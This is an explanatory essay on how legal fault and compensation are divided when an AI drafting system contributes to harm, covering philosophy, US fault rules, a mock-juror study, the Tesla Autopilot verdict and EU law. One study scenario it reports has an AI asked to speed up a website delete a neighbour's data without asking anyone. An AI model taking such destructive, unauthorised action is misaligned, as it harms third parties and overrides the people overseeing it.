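Several of the causal measures assign a number to the AI system or the draft it wrote. In the pharmacy case, the wrong draft has a degree of responsibility of 1, and Braham and van Hees's method gives it half of the total. But a hospital cannot discipline software, and a patient cannot collect damages from it. Unless a person or company takes on the AI's share, the patient goes without that part of the compensation.

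### Can an AI system deserve blame?

Most philosophers say an AI system cannot answer for its own share of the blame, though for different reasons. Porter and colleagues' reason is that it cannot choose to act otherwise. They list other reasons, including that it lacks sentience, consciousness or understanding, or that it cannot act for reasons of its own.

A minority disagrees. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts by itself and can change how it behaves. They would hold such a system accountable but not responsible, and would sanction it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List tentatively defends the stronger view that a sufficiently advanced AI system might be responsible,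 since people hold companies responsible even though companies have no feelings either.

Porter and colleagues treat companies as moral agents only because companies consist of people who can choose what to do. For current systems, that is a fair reply to List. His argument would not cover a program that drafts medication orders anyway, because such a program cannot reason about what it ought to do.

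Even if an AI system could deserve blame, it would have no money to compensate victims. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they cause. Someone else would have to provide the money, so lawmakers would still have to decide which company pays.

### Comparative fault and joint liability

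American courts already have rules for dividing a loss among several parties. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's own percentage. A few states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Other states bar victims from recovering anything once their share reaches 50% or 51%.

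Separate rules determine what each defendant owes. Under proportionate liability, defendants pay only their own percentages of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one defendant, who may then seek part of the money from the others. Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the blame reaches a threshold, such as 51%.

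Suppose a court accepts the split from the Shapley calculation, 45% for the pharmacist and 55% for the developer, and the patient's loss is $100,000. The table shows the most each could have to pay. In the last two columns, the patient is 10% at fault for leaving an allergy off a form, and the pharmacist and developer divide the remaining 90% in the same ratio.

| Rule | Pharmacist | Developer | Pharmacist, patient 10% at fault | Developer, patient 10% at fault |
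|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $45,000 | $55,000 | $40,500 | $49,500 |
| Joint and several | $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several from 51% | $45,000 | $100,000 | $40,500 | $49,500 |

The patient never receives more than the loss, so the choice of rule matters mainly when somebody cannot pay. If the developer is bankrupt, the patient gets $45,000 under proportionate liability and $100,000 under joint and several liability.

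The 51% rule is very sensitive to the percentages. If the pharmacist cannot pay, a blameless patient can collect the full $100,000 from the developer. A patient who is 10% at fault can collect only $49,500, because the developer's share has fallen from 55% to 49.5%. The 55% depended on an estimate that the developer could have cut its error rate to 0.2%, and no estimate of that kind is precise enough to justify a difference of about $50,000.

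### Is the AI an employee or a product?

The pharmacist would rarely pay her share herself, because under vicarious liability her employer owes all of it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. In the rushed pharmacist's case, the hospital would answer for 36%, which is her 21% plus its own 15%.

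One proposal for the AI's share is to treat the system as if it were an employee. A company that replaced its staff with software would then owe as much for the software's mistakes as it had for the staff's, so it could not escape liability by automating.

The alternative is to treat the AI as a product. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, which means the victim does not have to prove carelessness. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Most AI companies can do the same.

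These two analogies differ on who answers for the AI's share. If the AI system and the pharmacist each have half of the responsibility, as on Braham and van Hees's count, then under the employee analogy the hospital answers for both halves, because it employs the pharmacist and runs the system. The developer answers for the AI's half under the product analogy.

But the product analogy works only if the product is defective, and a system that is wrong once in a hundred drafts may not be. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The developer's Shapley share depended on a similar question, namely how far the developer could have reduced the error rate. If no better design was available and the hospital wasn't careless either, the patient may have to bear the AI's half.

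### Where mock jurors put the AI's fault

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* is a November 2026 experiment on who ordinary people think should answer for the AI's share. The 199 participants, all Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, each read two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that built and deployed it.

The story closest to oversight involves two neighbors who share a web server. One asks an AI system to speed up his restaurant's website, without mentioning that the server also holds his neighbor's data. The AI deletes a large amount of older data without asking anyone, and most of it belongs to the neighbor's business. The neighbor had set up the server and ignored advice to make backups. In the other stories, an AI leaks a novelist's manuscript, a man harms his kidneys after receiving an AI-written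 diet and a friend's advice to fast, and a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.

The researchers first taught participants a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if it had been careless, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Participants then divided 100% among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system.

About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so in 97 of the 389 answers across all stories. One participant gave it 2% for the leaked manuscript, another gave it 65% for the deleted data because the AI hadn't checked with anyone, and in two answers the AI got all of the fault. Participants who thought of everyday AI systems as having more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI (correlations of about 0.1).

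The researchers next told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three participants who had given identical answers about the manuscript show how differently people can do this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI listed | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
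| One scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the company should take the AI's whole share, some of that share "leaked" to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. If everyone else's share should instead be scaled up in proportion, there was leakage in only 26 of 95 answers (27%), excluding the two in which the AI had taken all of the fault.

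The 73% figure therefore depends on a view about who should answer for an AI system. That view is hard to defend for the diet and fake kidnapping stories, which the researchers wrote so that the company had not contributed to the harm. They account for about 25 of the 97 answers. The 27% figure avoids this problem, but it counts only the answers in which the company got less than its proportional share. Other participants gave the company more than that, including one who gave it the AI's whole 15%, so the figure doesn't show that companies get less than their proportional share on average. The study also had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI listed both times, so some participants may simply have changed their minds.

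Still, the results should concern hospitals and courts, because when a verdict form leaves out the AI, some people assign its share of the blame to the person who was using the system instead of the company that made it.

### How jurors reacted to the cut-offs

In the last stage, participants learned one of several sets of liability rules and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe. Some saw only the gradual rules, comparative fault and proportionate liability. The others saw one rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability from 51% of the fault. The researchers expected these participants to adjust their percentages to help the victim.

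Participants crossed the cut-off they had learned about in only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), and nine of those changes favored the victim. Among those who saw only the gradual rules, 3 of 131 answers (2.3%) crossed the same lines. None of the four cut-off rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they raised the chance of an answer on the victim's side of the line by about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost 0 to almost 8.

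The participants who did cross the threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, though nothing in the story suggested this. Another lowered a victim's share from 50%, which would have barred any compensation, to 49%, and gave the same reasons as before.

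The researchers conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to careless users and deployers of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault for rich companies. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because many participants started too far from a cut-off to cross it with a small change, and no real victim stood to lose money. The researchers also cite a study of real verdicts, which found that juries assigned victims more than 50% of the fault less often in states where doing so bars recovery, though other differences between the states could explain that result.

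A joint and several rule would also not help victims who are assigned part of the AI's share of the blame, because their compensation falls by that amount before anyone works out which defendant pays.

### A real jury's split

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between a driver who reached for his phone while overseeing Autopilot and Tesla, the system's maker. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the damages before division at $59 million for the dead woman's family and $70 million for her injured boyfriend. Tesla's 33% of that $129 million is about $42.6 million, which matches the more than $42 million reported in Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could also have pursued Tesla for the driver's $86 million. The driver had settled with them before the trial.

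The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed far more than the driver's share, even though the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which depends on the condition of the car rather than on Tesla's carelessness. The percentages therefore compare the driver's inattention with a defect in the car. The punitive damages come closer to a judgment of blame. Hanson Bridgett reports that the judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew about the danger and how serious its misconduct was.

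Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. In its July brief to the appeals court, the Washington Legal Foundation argues that a manufacturer cannot owe punitive damages if it followed industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if a third party was mainly at fault. It cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what the group considers similar facts. The third condition would turn the jury's percentages into another cut-off, since a company could avoid punitive damages whenever the overseer's share was larger.

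### The law in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties but does not divide blame. Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand, override and stop it. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to competent people with enough authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

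Neither article had taken effect by December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, and software that drafts medication orders would probably count as a medical device.

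Many existing systems will be exempt even then. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The same amendment weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

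Compensation comes from other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes companies strictly liable for defects. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

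Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act or omission, such as an overseer's carelessness, contributed to the damage. If a defect in the drafting system and the pharmacist's missed check together harmed a patient, the patient could recover the whole loss from the developer, not just 55%. The developer might then claim part of it back from the hospital under national law. The patient's own fault can still reduce the amount the patient recovers.

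The patient would first have to show that the system was defective, and the directive does not cover a hospital that merely used a sound system badly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a company had breached certain duties, including some in the AI Act, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output unless the company rebutted this. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who sues a hospital for poor oversight therefore has to rely on national negligence law.

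### The law in the United States

No American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, so patients and other victims rely on general injury law. Colorado has gone furthest in specifying how to divide fault. From January 2027, when an automated system materially influences an important decision and someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination law, courts will divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. An employee who reviewed the decision gets no separate share.

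The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress in early December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A rule like this suits an AI agent that acts by itself, but is harder to apply to the pharmacy, where the system only wrote a draft that took effect when a person approved it. A developer would probably argue that the person who approved the draft took the harmful action.

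A Florida bill would instead have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, notes that its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Do oversight duties protect overseers?

The AI Act places oversight duties on providers and deployers, and Articles 14 and 26 place none on the overseer herself. This should help an overseer such as a pharmacist whose hospital never told her how often marked drafts are wrong, because her lawyer can cite a specific duty under Article 26 that the hospital failed to perform. The hospital's failure also helps her argue that her role was not achievable with the support available, and so failed Porter and colleagues' test.

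*Benavides* gives some support to the idea that an overseer's carelessness does not automatically free the manufacturer from responsibility. The driver admitted that he had looked down for his phone, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 company video, cited in the court's pre-trial opinion, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A company that advertises its overseer as a formality will find it harder to argue later that the overseer was the main safeguard.

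There is also good evidence that a duty makes its holder easier to blame. Porter and colleagues describe the nearest operator as a "liability sink", who bears the legal liability for a failure because she is often the easiest person to sue. Their examples are the Uber safety driver, the only party prosecutors charged over the Tempe crash, and clinicians who act on a wrong AI recommendation. They report that one study therefore advised health services to use only AI tools that present information, not ones that recommend treatments, until product liability law catches up.

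Manufacturers can also use an overseer's duty in their own defense. Tesla repeatedly warned that Autopilot does not replace attentive driving, which gave the driver a duty to pay attention, and the Washington Legal Foundation's brief relies on those warnings to defend Tesla.

The mock jurors' answers also support this. Before dividing the fault, they marked whether each party had helped cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. The researchers ranked the parties by these marks, so that an obligation or an ability to prevent the harm moved a party up. Once the AI was off the list, the higher-ranked party in a pair got at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been assigned at random. The ranking does not separate the effects of obligation and ability, but the result suggests that writing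 "must check every draft" into a pharmacist's job description would raise her share of the fault.

Parties with identical marks got shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Participants' percentages therefore matched their reasons much less consistently than their rankings did. This is a problem for any rule that depends on whether a share is 49% or 51%.

An overseer's protection from blame depends largely on whether the duty falls on her or on the organization that employs her. A hospital could try to meet Article 26 by giving a trained pharmacist the authority to reject drafts, then send her 800 of them in a shift. Article 26 also requires "necessary support", and courts will have to decide whether that includes enough time to check. If it does, the hospital is in breach when she misses an error because she had too many drafts to review. If it means only a manual and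 a help desk, the hospital can show that it complied and that she approved the draft.
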